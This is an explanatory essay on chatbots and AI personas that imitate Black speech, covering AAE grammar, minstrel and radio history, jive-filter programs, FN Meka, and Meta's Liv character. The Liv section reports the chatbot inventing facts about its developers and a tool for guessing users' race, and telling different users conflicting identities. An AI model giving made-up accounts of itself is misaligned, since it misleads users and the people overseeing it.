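# "AI blackface": chatbots that imitate Black slang and dialect, and the arguments for and against them

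## What "AI blackface" means, and the dialect it concerns

Critics use the term "AI blackface" to accuse companies of demeaning Black people with chatbots, avatars and other AI characters that present themselves as Black or imitate Black speech. The name comes from minstrel shows, in which performers in dark makeup caricatured Black people, and critics usually apply it to companies where few Black people had a say over the product. Much of the dispute concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many, though not all, African Americans speak, as do some other people. Others think a chatbot should be able to speak a user's own dialect, or that imitating Black speech harms nobody.

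A product demonstration from early 2025 illustrates the dispute. The musician will.i.am appeared on a panel to show RAiDiO.FYI, a feature from his company FYI.AI that works like a radio station whose host the listener can talk to. One host was "Flowing with the vibes", an AI persona (a character that a chatbot is instructed to play) that its makers meant to be a young Black woman. National News Broadcast's *Qualcomm and Will.i.ams FYI.AI has a digital blackface problem* (2025) quotes two of the persona's lines: "Chaaa, what's up my peeps!" and "You know I gotta keep it real with you, always bringing that authenticity."

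A critic hears a machine claiming to be authentic in phrases that sound like a marketing department's idea of how young Black women talk. The article made roughly this criticism, comparing the delivery to a corporate AI trying too hard. A defender would point out that will.i.am is Black and that radio hosts put on a manner anyway, and might add that the likely alternative was another assistant that sounded like a newsreader.

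### From video games to chatbots

An older term, "digital blackface", refers to the use of digital media by people who are not Black to take on Black images, voices or identities. *A Look into Digital Blackface, Culture Vultures, & How to Read Racism* (2021) credits Joshua Lumpkin Green with coining it and cites his 2006 master's thesis, *Digital Blackface: The Repackaging of the Black Masculine Image*. Green wrote about video games, among other things, and about what happens when a player of any race can spend hours playing a Black character. Miletic's history of voice acting in games, *Avatar ‘n’ Andy*, quotes Green on "the current appropriation of the black masculine body" and traces the idea back to 1999, when Adam Clay Powell used the term "high-tech blackface", arguing that players "become" the stereotypes on the screen. By 2015 Shawn Alexander Allen was using Green's term more narrowly,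 for the casting of White actors to voice Black characters.

Lauren Michele Jackson extended the term from games to reaction GIFs, the short looping clips that people post in place of a written reply. She did so in a 2014 article on memes and again in a 2017 piece for *Teen Vogue* that reached far more readers. On her account, a White person who answers a message with a clip of a Black woman rolling her eyes is borrowing a Black face to express a feeling. Jackson wrote that the term "does not describe intent, but an act", that of "inhabiting a black persona". Miletic prefers her definition to the others because it rules out the usual excuse that nobody meant any offence.

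The term then spread to several kinds of AI system. In January 2025 the columnist Karen Attiah applied it to Liv, a Meta chatbot character presented as a Black queer mother, in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025). At the end of that year Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) extended it to viral videos of the kind anyone can make with OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo 3, including one of Black women screaming and pounding on a shop door. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* (2026) uses the newer label in its title and summarises an investigation of more than 100 social media accounts, run from 34 countries, that posted sexualised AI-generated depictions of Black women. Hill's *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (2026) reports that critics made the same complaint in November 2026 about Emma, the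 company's lifelike avatar with the looks, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman.

The term's meaning has shifted. When Green and Jackson used it, the impersonator was a person who was not Black. A chatbot has no race, so anyone who applies the term to one has to decide who the performer is, such as the staff who wrote the character's instructions or the user who typed a request. National News Broadcast avoids this difficulty with a definition based on imitating Black culture "in exaggerated, stereotypical ways", adding only that Black creators are often missing. A product from a Black founder can meet that definition, but it is doubtful whether it meets Jackson's. Hers is broader in another respect, since it does not require exaggeration and would also cover a faultless impersonation. Some disputes over whether a given chatbot is "really" blackface probably arise because each side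 is using a different definition.

AAE has a grammar, and a chatbot that imitates the dialect can get it wrong because it composes new sentences. GIFs did not raise this problem because they show something a real person did, such as rolling her eyes.

### The grammar of AAE

Since William Labov's work of the early 1970s, linguists have treated AAE as a system of rules rather than as faulty English. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that this view is still contested outside linguistics. Some of the rules concern pronunciation, but the ones that matter most for text concern verbs and negatives, and four of these recur in research on chatbots. The examples below come from Dunlap and McCoy's *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), which pairs each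 with its equivalent in Standard American English, the variety expected in US schools, offices and newscasts.

| Feature | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be doing too much. | He is always doing too much. |
| Dropped copula | Your mama a weight-lifter. | Your mama is a weight-lifter. |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems. | I don't ever have any problems. |
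| Perfective "done" | I done lost my wallet. | I have lost my wallet. |

AAE speakers may leave out the copula, the verb "to be" in its linking role. "He working" means that he is at work now. Habitual "be" marks an action that someone does regularly, so "He be working" means that he works as a habit. If a man with a night job is asleep at home at noon, "He be working" is true and "He working" is false. Standard American English has no verb form reserved for the habitual meaning in quite this way, and its speakers usually use the simple present or add a word such as "always".

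An imitator who takes "be" for a slangy "is" will therefore produce sentences like "he be working right now", which someone who knows the dialect will recognize as a mistake. Labov also found that AAE speakers can drop the copula "is" only roughly where standard English speakers can contract it. "He's working" can become "he working", but nobody contracts the "is" at the end of "I don't know where he is", and AAE speakers keep it there.

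In negative concord, two or more negative words in a clause express a single negation. The negated verb can also move to the front of a statement, as in "don't nobody know what I had", an example from De Timmerman and colleagues that means "nobody knows what I had". Perfective "done" goes before a verb in its past form and marks the action as complete. Several of these features also occur in other dialects, so one double negative is poor evidence that a text is in AAE.

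AAE also varies by region, generation and setting. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of transcribed interviews, includes people born from 1888 to 2005 in its samples from places including Detroit, Rochester and Atlanta. Many speakers code-switch, changing dialect to suit their audience, and may use more standard English with an interviewer who is unfamiliar or not African American. De Timmerman and colleagues therefore kept only the 48 interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the person interviewed. From these they drew 100 stretches of conversation, each five turns long, and a linguist marked every turn for five grammatical features, including habitual "be", the dropped copula and negative concord. The features were sparse even among friends and relatives. Habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns, and 37 of the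 100 stretches had none of the five features. Those 37 stretches were not necessarily in Standard American English, because the count leaves out pronunciation and much of the grammar. Still, a persona that used a dialect feature in every sentence would sound unlike most of these people.

Slang, by contrast, is informal vocabulary, and it can spread without any of the grammar. A speaker of Standard American English can start saying "my peeps" without changing how they use verbs. The two lines from the FYI.AI persona contain plenty of slang but none of the four features in the table. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish AAE, which has a distinct grammar and sound system, from queer slang, which consists of words, phrases and metaphors and is otherwise closer to Standard American English. AAE and queer slang overlap a good deal because drag and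 ballroom culture and prominent Black queer performers have shaped how queer people in general talk.

Whether a chatbot attempts the dialect or only uses slang affects what a critic can prove. A researcher can test attempted dialect by counting the uses of habitual "be" and comparing them with recorded speech. Slang alone contains little grammar to check, so the complaint has to be about taste, stereotype or ownership.

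### How dialect gets into a chatbot's replies

A chatbot's words come from a language model, a program that predicts how a piece of writing is likely to continue. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text. Given a passage from it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the numbers capture statistical patterns in the text, and Dunlap and McCoy note that these can include any prejudices common in it. To write a reply, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

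All the text already in a conversation affects which words the model is likely to produce next. If a user has written "he be working", words that tend to accompany such grammar in the training text become more likely in the reply. Post-training, when developers further train the model to answer in ways that people rate highly, seems to have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues (2026), cited by De Timmerman and colleagues, found that models trained to follow instructions tend to continue in Standard American English even when the preceding text is in AAE. Nothing in this process checks the output against a grammar of the dialect, so the result depends on how much AAE the training text contained and how much of that was imitation by people who don't speak it.

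Given this machinery, dialect can reach a reply by four routes, and an objection that is strong against one may be weak against another.

A company can build Black dialect into a chatbot by giving it a persona. The developer puts instructions before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and the model continues from them as it would from any other text. The instructions need not mention dialect. To test three small models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 27B), Dunlap and McCoy wrote a prompt that cast the model as an African American man or woman from a particular city who was giving an interview. They requested natural, conversational speech and specified no grammar. The models supplied the dialect from association, including a "you know what I'm sayin'?" from Llama. The word "blackface" applies most literally to this method, because the product is presented as a Black person.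 A critic can fairly ask who wrote the instructions and whether any of the writers were Black.

A user can ask for the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy also did this, with a prompt for 250 tweets in AAE. Other users might be AAE speakers who want a contract explained in familiar terms, screenwriters drafting a scene, or teenagers who want a laugh. In these cases the chatbot is not presenting an identity unprompted, and on Jackson's definition the user is the one inhabiting a Black persona, if anyone is. The company is then responsible mainly for quality, meaning whether the tweets resemble anything AAE speakers would write, and for deciding whether to refuse some requests.

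The chatbot may also mirror the user, as people constantly do with one another. Linguists call this accommodation. Basoah and colleagues note that someone who naively adopts the speech of a person from a minority may seem to be appropriating it and give offence, and they ask whether a language model runs the same risk. A user could also resent a chatbot for in effect guessing who they are from a few words and changing how it talks. Yet a chatbot that answers every AAE speaker in Standard American English could seem to be correcting them. So far, models that haven't been told to adapt seem more likely to answer in Standard American English than to mirror the user. When De Timmerman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without its reasoning mode, and GPT-4.1 mini continue real CORAAL conversations, all three set-ups produced less AAE than the human speakers had. These were the cheaper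 models of 2025, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

Chatbots can also use borrowed slang without any of these prompts. If someone asks for a caption for a birthday photo, the reply might include "slay", a word that drag and ballroom culture popularised. People of every background now use it online, so it is common in the training text and the model can produce it without a cue about anyone's race. The charge of impersonation is weak here, because no one has pretended to be Black and the developers may not have noticed the word. Critics can still object to the lack of credit and to unequal treatment. A company's product can sound friendly using Black vocabulary, while schools, as De Timmerman and colleagues note, routinely assess children who speak AAE against the norms of Standard American English.

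## Earlier imitations of Black speech, from minstrel shows to computer programs

White Americans have imitated Black speech for entertainment for about two centuries, often without makeup. The practice began with minstrel shows, in which White performers darkened their faces with burnt cork and sang, danced and told jokes as comic Black southerners, mainly for White working-class men in northern cities. Thomas D. Rice became a star around 1830 with a song and dance called "Jump Jim Crow", and in 1843 the Virginia Minstrels performed a full evening of such material in New York.

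The talk in minstrel shows followed a fixed pattern. The performers sat in a semicircle with a master of ceremonies, the interlocutor, in the middle and a comedian at each end. The interlocutor asked questions in pompous formal English, and the end men misunderstood them, answered in dialect and mangled long words. Much of the comedy came from the contrast between the two kinds of English.

Minstrel writers put this voice on paper by respelling words in scripts and song sheets. One printed version of Rice's song has the line "First on de heel tap, den on the toe", which uses both "de" and "the". "De" and "den" record a pronunciation that many AAE speakers use. Eye dialect, such as "wuz" for "was" and "sez" for "says", spells out what nearly every American says, so it shows only that the writer wants the speaker to look ignorant.

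Historians disagree about what White audiences got out of minstrel shows. According to *Performing blackness, forming whiteness* (Bucholtz and Lopez, 2011), scholars took minstrelsy for a fair picture of Black southerners until the 1970s. Later historians have treated it as evidence about White people. Alexander Saxton and David Roediger stressed the political and economic uses of its racism, and Michael Rogin argued that it helped European immigrants become Americans. Eric Lott's *Love and Theft* (1993) found an anxious desire for blackness mixed with contempt. W. T. Lhamon went further and saw the potential for an alliance between Black and working-class White people. Some lyrics fit that reading, such as Rice's line "An' I caution all white dandies not to come in my way."

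Most White minstrels liked the Black music and dance they borrowed and took pride in what they thought was an accurate imitation, but they still portrayed Black people as fools and thieves. "We love this culture" is therefore a weaker defence of an imitation than it sounds. Black performers also worked in minstrelsy, in large numbers after the Civil War and often in burnt cork, but they got onto the stage by playing a part that White performers had already defined.

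### Amos 'n' Andy

On radio, White performers could imitate Black characters with their voices alone, without makeup. In 1928 two White men, Freeman Gosden and Charles Correll, began broadcasting *Amos 'n' Andy* from a Chicago station. They wrote the scripts and for years played nearly all the parts, including the title characters, two Black men from Georgia who go north and run a one-car taxi company. NBC took the series national in 1929, and at its height it had perhaps 40 million listeners, about a third of the country. Amos was earnest, and Andy was lazy and pompous. The Kingfish, who ran their lodge, was usually trying to swindle one of them. Andy's catchphrase, "I'se regusted", garbled "disgusted" in the way minstrel end men garbled long words.

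Black listeners were divided from the start. In 1931 the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a leading Black newspaper, set out to collect a million signatures to get the programme off the air. That summer the *Chicago Defender*, another leading Black newspaper, hosted Gosden and Correll at its annual children's picnic. Many Black families listened, and some recognised the characters and their money troubles from real life.

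When CBS moved the series to television in 1951, Black actors took over the roles. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) still protested that every character in the only television series with an all-Black cast was "either a clown or a crook", which left White viewers with no other portrayals for comparison. Defenders replied that the show was funny and gave Black actors rare, well-paid work. CBS stopped making it in 1953 but kept selling repeats until 1966. Henry Louis Gates Jr. wrote in 1989 that he liked to screen episodes for Black friends who disapproved of the show, and that they soon struggled not to laugh.

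Spencer Williams, the Black actor who played Andy on television, later described an argument about the dialect with Gosden, a White man who had made his name imitating Black speech. Gosden wanted "dis here and dat dere", and Williams refused, telling him, "I ought to know how Negroes talk." In the dispute over definitions, Lauren Michele Jackson's account of digital blackface emphasizes who inhabits whom, and by that standard the television series looks much less objectionable than the radio one. The NAACP objected to exaggeration and stereotype, so changing the cast did not address its complaint.

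### The stock characters and how they talk

Four characters recur across these media, each with a distinct way of speaking. The clown, who descends from the minstrel end man, drawls, misunderstands and misuses long words. Lincoln Perry became famous in the 1930s for playing him in films under the name Stepin Fetchit. The mammy is a large, loyal servant who scolds and comforts a White family, often calling them "honey" and "chile". Hattie McDaniel won an Academy Award for the role in *Gone with the Wind* (1939). A White man, Marlin Hurt, was the first to voice Beulah, a popular mammy character on 1940s radio.

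The hustler, such as the Kingfish, talks fast and persuasively. By the 1970s the type had become the street informant fluent in "jive", such as Huggy Bear in the police series *Starsky & Hutch*. The sassy friend tells a White heroine the blunt truth and seldom has a story of her own. An earlier version was the Kingfish's wife, Sapphire, whose name became a label for the scolding Black woman. The friend's dialogue has little dialect grammar and consists mostly of attitude and expressions such as "girl" and "mm-hmm". The FYI.AI persona's promise to "keep it real" is similar.

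Films use AAE almost entirely for comic, criminal and minor characters, according to a scholar of film dialect in an interview published by CaMP Anthropology. Will Smith switches into it for jokes in *Men in Black* and to play a criminal in *Suicide Squad*, but uses standard English in serious parts such as *I Am Legend*. Lea Harper's 2006 study, cited by Bucholtz and Lopez, found that even Black actors' film dialect had a much reduced grammar. Earlier research on television comedies described the aim as sounding "black but not too black".

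By 1980 jive was familiar enough to be the subject of a joke. In that year's film *Airplane!*, two Black passengers speak slang so dense that English subtitles appear, and an elderly White woman offers to interpret because she speaks jive. The two actors, Norman Alexander Gibbs and Al White, worked out much of their own dialogue. The scene makes fun of White people for not understanding the men, but it also presents Black speech as a foreign language. It soon inspired software as well.

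### Linguistic minstrelsy and mock language

Bucholtz and Lopez use the term "linguistic minstrelsy" for performances that imitate Black speech as blackface did, but usually without the makeup. They collected 59 Hollywood films from 1976 to 2008 in which a middle-class White character uses features of African American English (AAE). They left out films such as *8 Mile*, whose White star also raps in a similar style offscreen, and films in which nobody remarks on a White character's dialect. The collection therefore shows how Hollywood does mockery, but not how common it is among all White uses of AAE on screen.

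The imitations resembled one another closely. Actors dropped the "r" in "door" and turned "the" into "de". They flattened the vowel of "I" to "ah" even in positions where that is more typical of White southerners. They said "yo" constantly in nearly every film from the 1990s on. The other recurring slang tended to be about sex and violence, while words little known outside Black communities, such as "saddity" (roughly, "stuck-up"), never appeared. Actors rarely used the more complex grammar except for "be", which they used often and sometimes as a plain substitute for "is". In *Bulworth* (1998), Warren Beatty plays a senator who takes up rap. His line "they be speaking for the richest twenty percent" is a plausible use of "be" to mark a habitual action, but he also says "when you be a senator", which describes a continuous state.

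Unlike minstrel shows, these films have two targets. In *Bringing Down the House* (2003), Steve Martin plays a lawyer who buys hip-hop clothes from two young Black men and walks into a nightclub asking "what's the dealio?" The audience laughs at a White man failing to sound Black. Bucholtz and Lopez argue that this may do more harm than older minstrelsy, because filmmakers can always say the joke is on the White character, even though the audience needs the stereotype of the tough, oversexed Black man to understand it. They also credit the film with letting Queen Latifah's character mock the lawyer back, using a "white" voice to praise his house for being sterile and bland. Their evidence comes from the films, not from what viewers thought or did afterwards.

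In *Minstrelsy speaking*, Lopez (2018) looked at three films in which White characters wear blackface makeup, and found that the device requires a Black character to criticise, forgive or authorise the performance. *Bringing Down the House* has a similar moment without the makeup near the end, when Latifah's character affectionately tells the lawyer that he isn't white.

In *Language, Race, and White Public Space*, the linguistic anthropologist Jane Hill (1998) offers an explanation of why people who imitate a group's speech seldom think they are insulting anyone. She studied what she called Mock Spanish, the joking use of phrases like "no problemo" by Americans who mostly don't speak Spanish. Speakers will happily admit that such a phrase makes them seem relaxed, funny and worldly, but they deny what it also conveys about the people imitated. Hill argued that "mañana" is a funny way to say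 "later" only to someone who already has an image of Spanish speakers as lazy.

Her best-known example is from *Terminator 2* (1991), in which a boy tells Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg to stop answering "Affirmative", because "You gotta listen to the way people talk", and teaches him "No problemo" and "Hasta la vista, baby". The borrowed phrases make the cyborg likeable. Hill's longer essay, *Mock Spanish*, adds that the boy says "Adios" when he destroys a piece of the evil cyborg, while the good cyborg says "Goodbye" to his human friends. A company that adds "my peeps" to make its assistant friendlier uses a similar technique.

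Hill's claim that nobody can get the joke without the stereotype is hard to prove, since a child who says "no problemo" may just like the sound of it. She supported the claim with greeting cards that pair such phrases with crude drawings of Mexicans, and with the reactions of Spanish speakers, including a school counsellor who noticed that most teachers used Spanish only for "something negative". She also conceded that AAE is a harder case, because white speakers have absorbed so much of it that "What's happening?" may not sound at all Black to the person saying it, although Black listeners may still recognize its origin. Her analysis therefore fits an AI radio host with a Black persona better than a single "slay" in a photo caption.

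Mockery of AAE was sometimes openly political. In December 1996 the school board in Oakland, California, passed a resolution on using Ebonics, another name for AAE, to help Black pupils learn standard English. Parodies spread across the early web. In *Mock Ebonics*, Ronkin and Karn (1999) examined 23 such pages and analysed nine in depth, about 226,000 words in all. They found that the parodies consistently used spelling, grammar, meaning and usage to make the dialect look defective, and argued that the parodies shifted the blame for poor school results from a racist society to Black pupils and their communities.

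### How a few forms come to stand for a people

Imitation begins when outsiders notice the features of African American English that differ most from their own English. Habitual "be" stands out, though De Timmerman and colleagues found it only rarely in recorded conversation. Outsiders overlook less striking features, such as the way many speakers pronounce a final "d".

A performer then copies the form without following its rule, using it more often and in the wrong places. In a parody this is deliberate, because the audience has to recognize the imitation. Next, the performance ties the form to a type of person. A grandmother may use habitual "be" to talk about her church choir, but on screen it tends to come with guns, money and sex. Bucholtz and Lopez call this narrowing "indexical regimentation", in which a form that could suggest many things about a speaker ends up suggesting very few.

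Viewers who rarely hear AAE from its speakers learn to associate the dialect with a stock character, and a writer can then evoke that whole character with just a "yo". The next imitator copies the earlier imitation because it is easier to find than a real speaker and audiences already understand it. Language models also learn from film and television scripts, among other texts. This process can happen without anyone involved disliking Black people. The claim about viewers is the least well supported, because these linguists studied performances rather than audiences.

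### Programs that "translate" into Black speech

In 1986 Daniel Klein and Clement Cole wrote a small Unix program that turned ordinary English into "jive". *Tizzletalk?* (Zimmer, 2005), a post to a linguistics mailing list, traced the program's inspiration to the *Airplane!* scene in which characters speak jive. *Online Imagined Black English* (Abreu, 2015) cited the program as evidence that linguistic minstrelsy had begun online by 1986.

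The code survives in the file *jive.l* (Klein and Cole, 1986) and is essentially a list of letter patterns, each with a replacement. The program reads a text from left to right. At each point it finds the rule that matches the longest run of letters and prints that rule's replacement. It copies anything that no rule covers.

| In the original | What the rules do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They, they | "th" becomes "d" | Dey, dey |
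| are | whole word replaced | is |
| working | "or" becomes "o'", "ing" becomes "in'" | wo'kin' |
| and | whole word replaced | an' |
| don't | whole word replaced | doan' |
| have | whole word replaced | gots' |
| money | whole word replaced | bre'd |

The filter's output is "Dey is always wo'kin' an' dey doan' gots' any bre'd." An AAE speaker might say "They be working all the time and they don't have no money." The filter changed eight of the ten words but produced neither of the grammatical features that mark the second sentence as AAE, because it has no rule for habitual "be" and none that turns "any" into "no" after a negative. It replaces "are" with "is" where many speakers would leave the verb out, and "don't gots" is doubtful in any dialect. The only rule that adds a "be" turns "I am" into "I's gots'ta be", so "I am tired" becomes, roughly, "I have to be tired".

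A program that matches letters also makes mistakes no person would. Bremford (1997), in *[Off-topic] Jive*, posted a passage of *Hamlet* run through a Linux version of such a program, introducing it as what Shakespeare would have written "had he been on some serious drugs at the time". "Make haste" became "make gots'tate" because the program replaced the "has" in "haste". "I think" became "I dink", although AAE speakers change "th" to "d" in words like "they", not in words like "think".

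Some of the substitutions have nothing to do with dialect. The filter changes "home" to "plantation", "buy" to "steal" and "food" to "catfish an' colluhd greens", and periodically changes "thing" to "wahtahmellun". John becomes "Rastus", an old minstrel name, and President Reagan becomes "Kingfish", 58 years after Gosden and Correll went on the air. The filter also uses eye dialect, such as "wuz", "whut" and "duz". The rules for "Mexican" and "Italian" each produce a slur, although a note at the top of the file states that "No racial or societal slurs are intended".

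Samuel Stoddard's website the Dialectizer extended the filter idea to any web page. Sociolinguistic Artifacts' *The Dialectizer* (2012) lists its options as Redneck, Jive, Cockney, Elmer Fudd, Swedish Chef, Moron, Pig Latin and Hacker. According to MetroActive, a text on the site headed "Why this site isn't racist" had Stoddard dismissing the concern by appealing to the acknowledgement of cultural differences. He suspended the service for a time in 2000 under pressure from companies that disliked seeing their web pages in hillbilly talk, according to a news story reposted on the Politech mailing list.

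Stoddard's defenders could fairly say that everyone was a target, though that doesn't explain the watermelon. Everyone was also a target in a later collection that GNU, a free-software project, describes as mimicking "a stereotyped or otherwise humorous dialect". Its manual, by Betts, Cole and colleagues (2003), lists "1970s Jive" between a character from *The Beverly Hillbillies* and a German accent, and also includes "Thick Asian accent" and "Effeminate male". But this equal treatment puts a dialect that millions of people speak in the same category as cartoon characters.

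John Beatty started Gizoogle as a joke in 2005. Gani (2013), in *So what's the deal with this Gizoogle shizzle?*, traces it partly to a television show by the rapper Snoop Dogg, whose "-izzle" wordplay it applied to any text. In an example from Microsoft's *On tha Internet, nobody knows yoe a dog*, a sentence about having a computer "in his home" ends "in his hizzy". Gizoogle also attempted some grammar, but made the common mistake of using "be", which marks habitual action in Black dialect, to say what something is. Fox News' *Gangsta search yo results with Gizoogle* quotes its version of an encyclopedia entry: "Da Lawrence Welk Show be a American televised musical variety sheezy".

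### FN Meka

FN Meka was an animated rapper with green braids and facial tattoos, a synthetic Black persona that a record label treated as an artist. The company Factory New launched him in 2019, and he gained about ten million followers on TikTok. Anthony Martini, a co-founder of Factory New, said in 2021 that a person performed the vocals while software that analysed popular songs helped with the words and music. It is unclear how much the software contributed.

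Capitol Records announced in August 2022 that it had signed FN Meka, then dropped him about ten days later. The activist group Industry Blackout had called the character an amalgamation of gross stereotypes. Critics pointed to his use of a racial slur and to an earlier image of a prison guard beating him. Capitol apologised for signing the project without asking enough about fairness and how the music was made. Kyle the Hooligan, a Black rapper, then said that he had supplied the original voice and that the company behind the character had cut him out without paying him.

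### How a chatbot compares

| | Performer | Author | Audience | Profit | Black performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minstrel show | White men in makeup, later Black troupes too | Mostly White performers and songwriters | At first mainly White working-class men | Troupes and music publishers | Almost absent at first, later present in the same roles |
| *Amos 'n' Andy* (radio) | Gosden and Correll | Gosden and Correll | A national audience, Black listeners included | The two stars, NBC and sponsors | Supporting parts only, and mostly in later years |
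| Jive filter | None | Klein and Cole | Computer users | Little or none | No role to fill |
| FN Meka | An animation with a human voice | Factory New, with some software | Social media users | Factory New, and Capitol had it kept him | One says the company used his voice unpaid |
| Chatbot | A language model | Developers, the user and the writers of its training text | Usually one user, who may speak AAE | The company | Varies by product, and often no one performs |

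The comparison gets difficult because a chatbot's words have no obvious author. Lopez's analysis of film blackface distinguishes the person who speaks the words, the person who writes them and the person whose views they express. Gosden and Correll wrote and spoke their own lines, so critics knew whom to petition. With chatbots, the charge of blackface is most convincing against whoever made an identifiable choice, such as launching a Black persona.

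The audience differs even more, since minstrels and film comedians performed Black speech mostly for people who were not Black, and none of them adjusted it to suit a Black listener's own way of talking. A chatbot can make that adjustment, which is why some people see it as a service. It is also harder to scrutinise, because its conversations are mostly private and no two are alike, whereas the *Courier* could quote a broadcast that millions had heard the night before. Anyone who ran *Hamlet* through the jive filter knew the result was a joke, but a fluent chatbot may pass for a fair sample of how Black people talk.

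Chatbots can take paid work from Black performers, as radio imitations did, but this depends on the product. A text assistant that uses dialect takes work from few actors. An AI radio host with a Black persona fills a job that a Black presenter could do, much as Marlin Hurt did when he voiced Beulah. Hattie McDaniel eventually took over Hurt's role, but a company that can generate the voice has less reason to hire anyone.

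## The case that dialect-speaking chatbots are a form of blackface

Critics of dialect-speaking chatbots often point to Liv, a character that Meta ran on Instagram until January 2025. Meta announced 28 AI characters in September 2023. Some were avatars of celebrities, which the company retired in 2024. The rest were invented people with their own profiles and photographs. According to Mashable's *Meta deletes AI character profiles after backlash, racism accusations* (2025), they included a Black retired businessman called "Grandpa Brian" and a dating coach called Carter. The invented characters attracted few users, and many stopped posting in 2024. In *Off Script* (Taylor, 2026), a comic about the affair, the artist recalls not knowing that they existed.

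Interest revived when Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president for generative AI products, told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". People went looking for Meta's older AI characters and found Liv, whose biography read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*, citing *Rolling Stone*, notes that the biography and a pinned post both called Liv an "AI managed by Meta". But the account looked like a real mother's, down to a generated picture of a little girl in a ballet costume.

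### Attiah's conversation with Liv

Karen Attiah, then a columnist at The Washington Post, started messaging Liv in early January 2025. The chatbot called her "gorgeous" and told her to "spill the tea", slang for sharing gossip. Attiah answered that she had no gossip and that this was a weird thing to say to someone it had just met. When she asked about its parents, it described a White mother of Irish and Polish descent and an African American father whose family came from Georgia. It said it celebrated its African American heritage with soul food, Juneteenth and Kwanzaa, and it praised its White mother's cooking: "my mom's fried chicken and collard greens are famous!"

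Attiah then asked the chatbot about its makers. It replied that they had modelled it on Gloria Pritchett, a straight Latina character in the comedy *Modern Family*. It said the team of twelve consisted of ten White men, one White woman and one Asian man, and that its leader was "Dr. Rachel Kim". It called the absence of Black creators "a pretty glaring omission given my identity!" When Attiah asked why anyone should use it, it wrote, "My existence currently perpetuates harm."

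Meanwhile, other people were posting conversations in which Liv gave conflicting accounts of its background. It told some users that it was Ethiopian and Italian, and told the journalist Parker Molloy that it had grown up in an Italian American home and had picked up African American English (AAE) from its "wife and her squad". When Attiah asked how it decided which story to tell, it answered that Kim's team had given it "demographic guessing tools" that worked from a user's language and choice of topics. It said Molloy's conversation had called for "neutral identity sharing", while Attiah's "forthright tone" and use of words like "heritage" had brought out its "true self". It agreed with Attiah that "neutral" meant White.

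Liv's profile was gone by midday on Friday, January 3. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that Meta also took down 27 other characters. A spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, said that a bug had stopped people from blocking the accounts and that Meta was "removing those accounts to fix the issue". The bug was probably real, since Instagram users had complained that they could not block, restrict or report the characters. But it is less convincing as the whole explanation, because Meta had left the accounts up for more than a year and deleted them only while the screenshots were spreading. Meta's statement did not mention race, and the company did not respond to NPR's request for comment for *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*.

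### What Liv's answers are worth

Liv's statements about its makers are not evidence of who built it. A language model can report facts about its developers only if those facts are in its training text or instructions, and there is no sign that Meta gave Liv a staff list. Without those facts, the model can still produce a plausible answer. Complaints about White male engineering teams are common online, so the reply to Attiah's question about the diversity of Liv's creators was predictable. The details also seem inconsistent, since a woman called Rachel Kim is hard to place on a team whose only woman is White and whose only Asian member is a man.

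Liv's explanation of how it chose an identity is worse, because the transcript contradicts it. Liv claimed that Attiah's talk of "heritage" had prompted the Black version of its story. In the conversation as she published it, Liv was the first to use that word, in the same message that introduced its African American father. Liv's profile had also described it as Black before any conversation began. Meta may have built a tool to guess users' backgrounds, but a simpler explanation is that Liv's instructions contained little family history and the model made up a new one in each conversation. Testing these explanations would have required sending Liv the same messages many times, from different accounts and in different dialects, but Meta deleted it too soon.

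Attiah wrote that she did not take Liv's output as necessarily factual, and on NPR she claimed only that it had "an element of truth" about how technology companies work. Her column is less careful in places. It treats a generated sentence as a confession when it concludes that Liv had "said the quiet part out loud: She was designed to cater to White audiences". The column also cites one fact that did not come from Liv: Meta's AI advisory group consisted entirely of White men. But Meta announced that group of outside businesspeople in May 2024, about eight months after it announced the characters, so the group's make-up is weak evidence of who wrote Liv.

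Even without the confession, the critics have a good deal of evidence. Meta published the biography and described the accounts in Mashable as "managed by humans", so people at the company evidently chose or approved a Black queer mother as a character. The transcript is sound evidence of how the product talked, whether or not what it said was true. Liv told one user that its real identity was "Black, queer and proud" and another that it was Italian American. Hayes had said publicly that such characters were meant to make Meta's apps more "entertaining and engaging". The claim that no Black person worked on Liv could still be true, but nobody outside Meta has shown it.

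### The critics' argument

Attiah and Lauren Michele Jackson wrote for newspapers and magazines and did not set out their arguments in steps, but between them they rely on four premises: that these systems perform a Black identity, that outsiders control and profit from the performance, that it consists of stock traits, and that it can take the place of Black people. A critic can accept some premises and reject others, and what would count as a remedy depends on which ones they accept.

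**The system performs a Black identity.** Jackson defines digital blackface as "inhabiting a black persona", regardless of intent, so a company could not excuse Liv by saying that it wanted more diverse characters. Attiah calls Liv "a chameleon-like minstrelsy" because whether it presented itself as Black depended on its audience.

White novelists and screenwriters often create Black characters, and few people think that every one of those is blackface. Attiah answers this objection by saying that a character in a book or film has a "narrative core", whereas Liv would turn into whatever the model predicted a user would engage with. A novel's heroine has the same ethnicity for every reader. This difference is real, but it counts against Liv more than against Black chatbot characters in general, because a developer could write a full biography into the instructions and test whether the model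 kept to it. Jackson's definition would still cover that steadier character.

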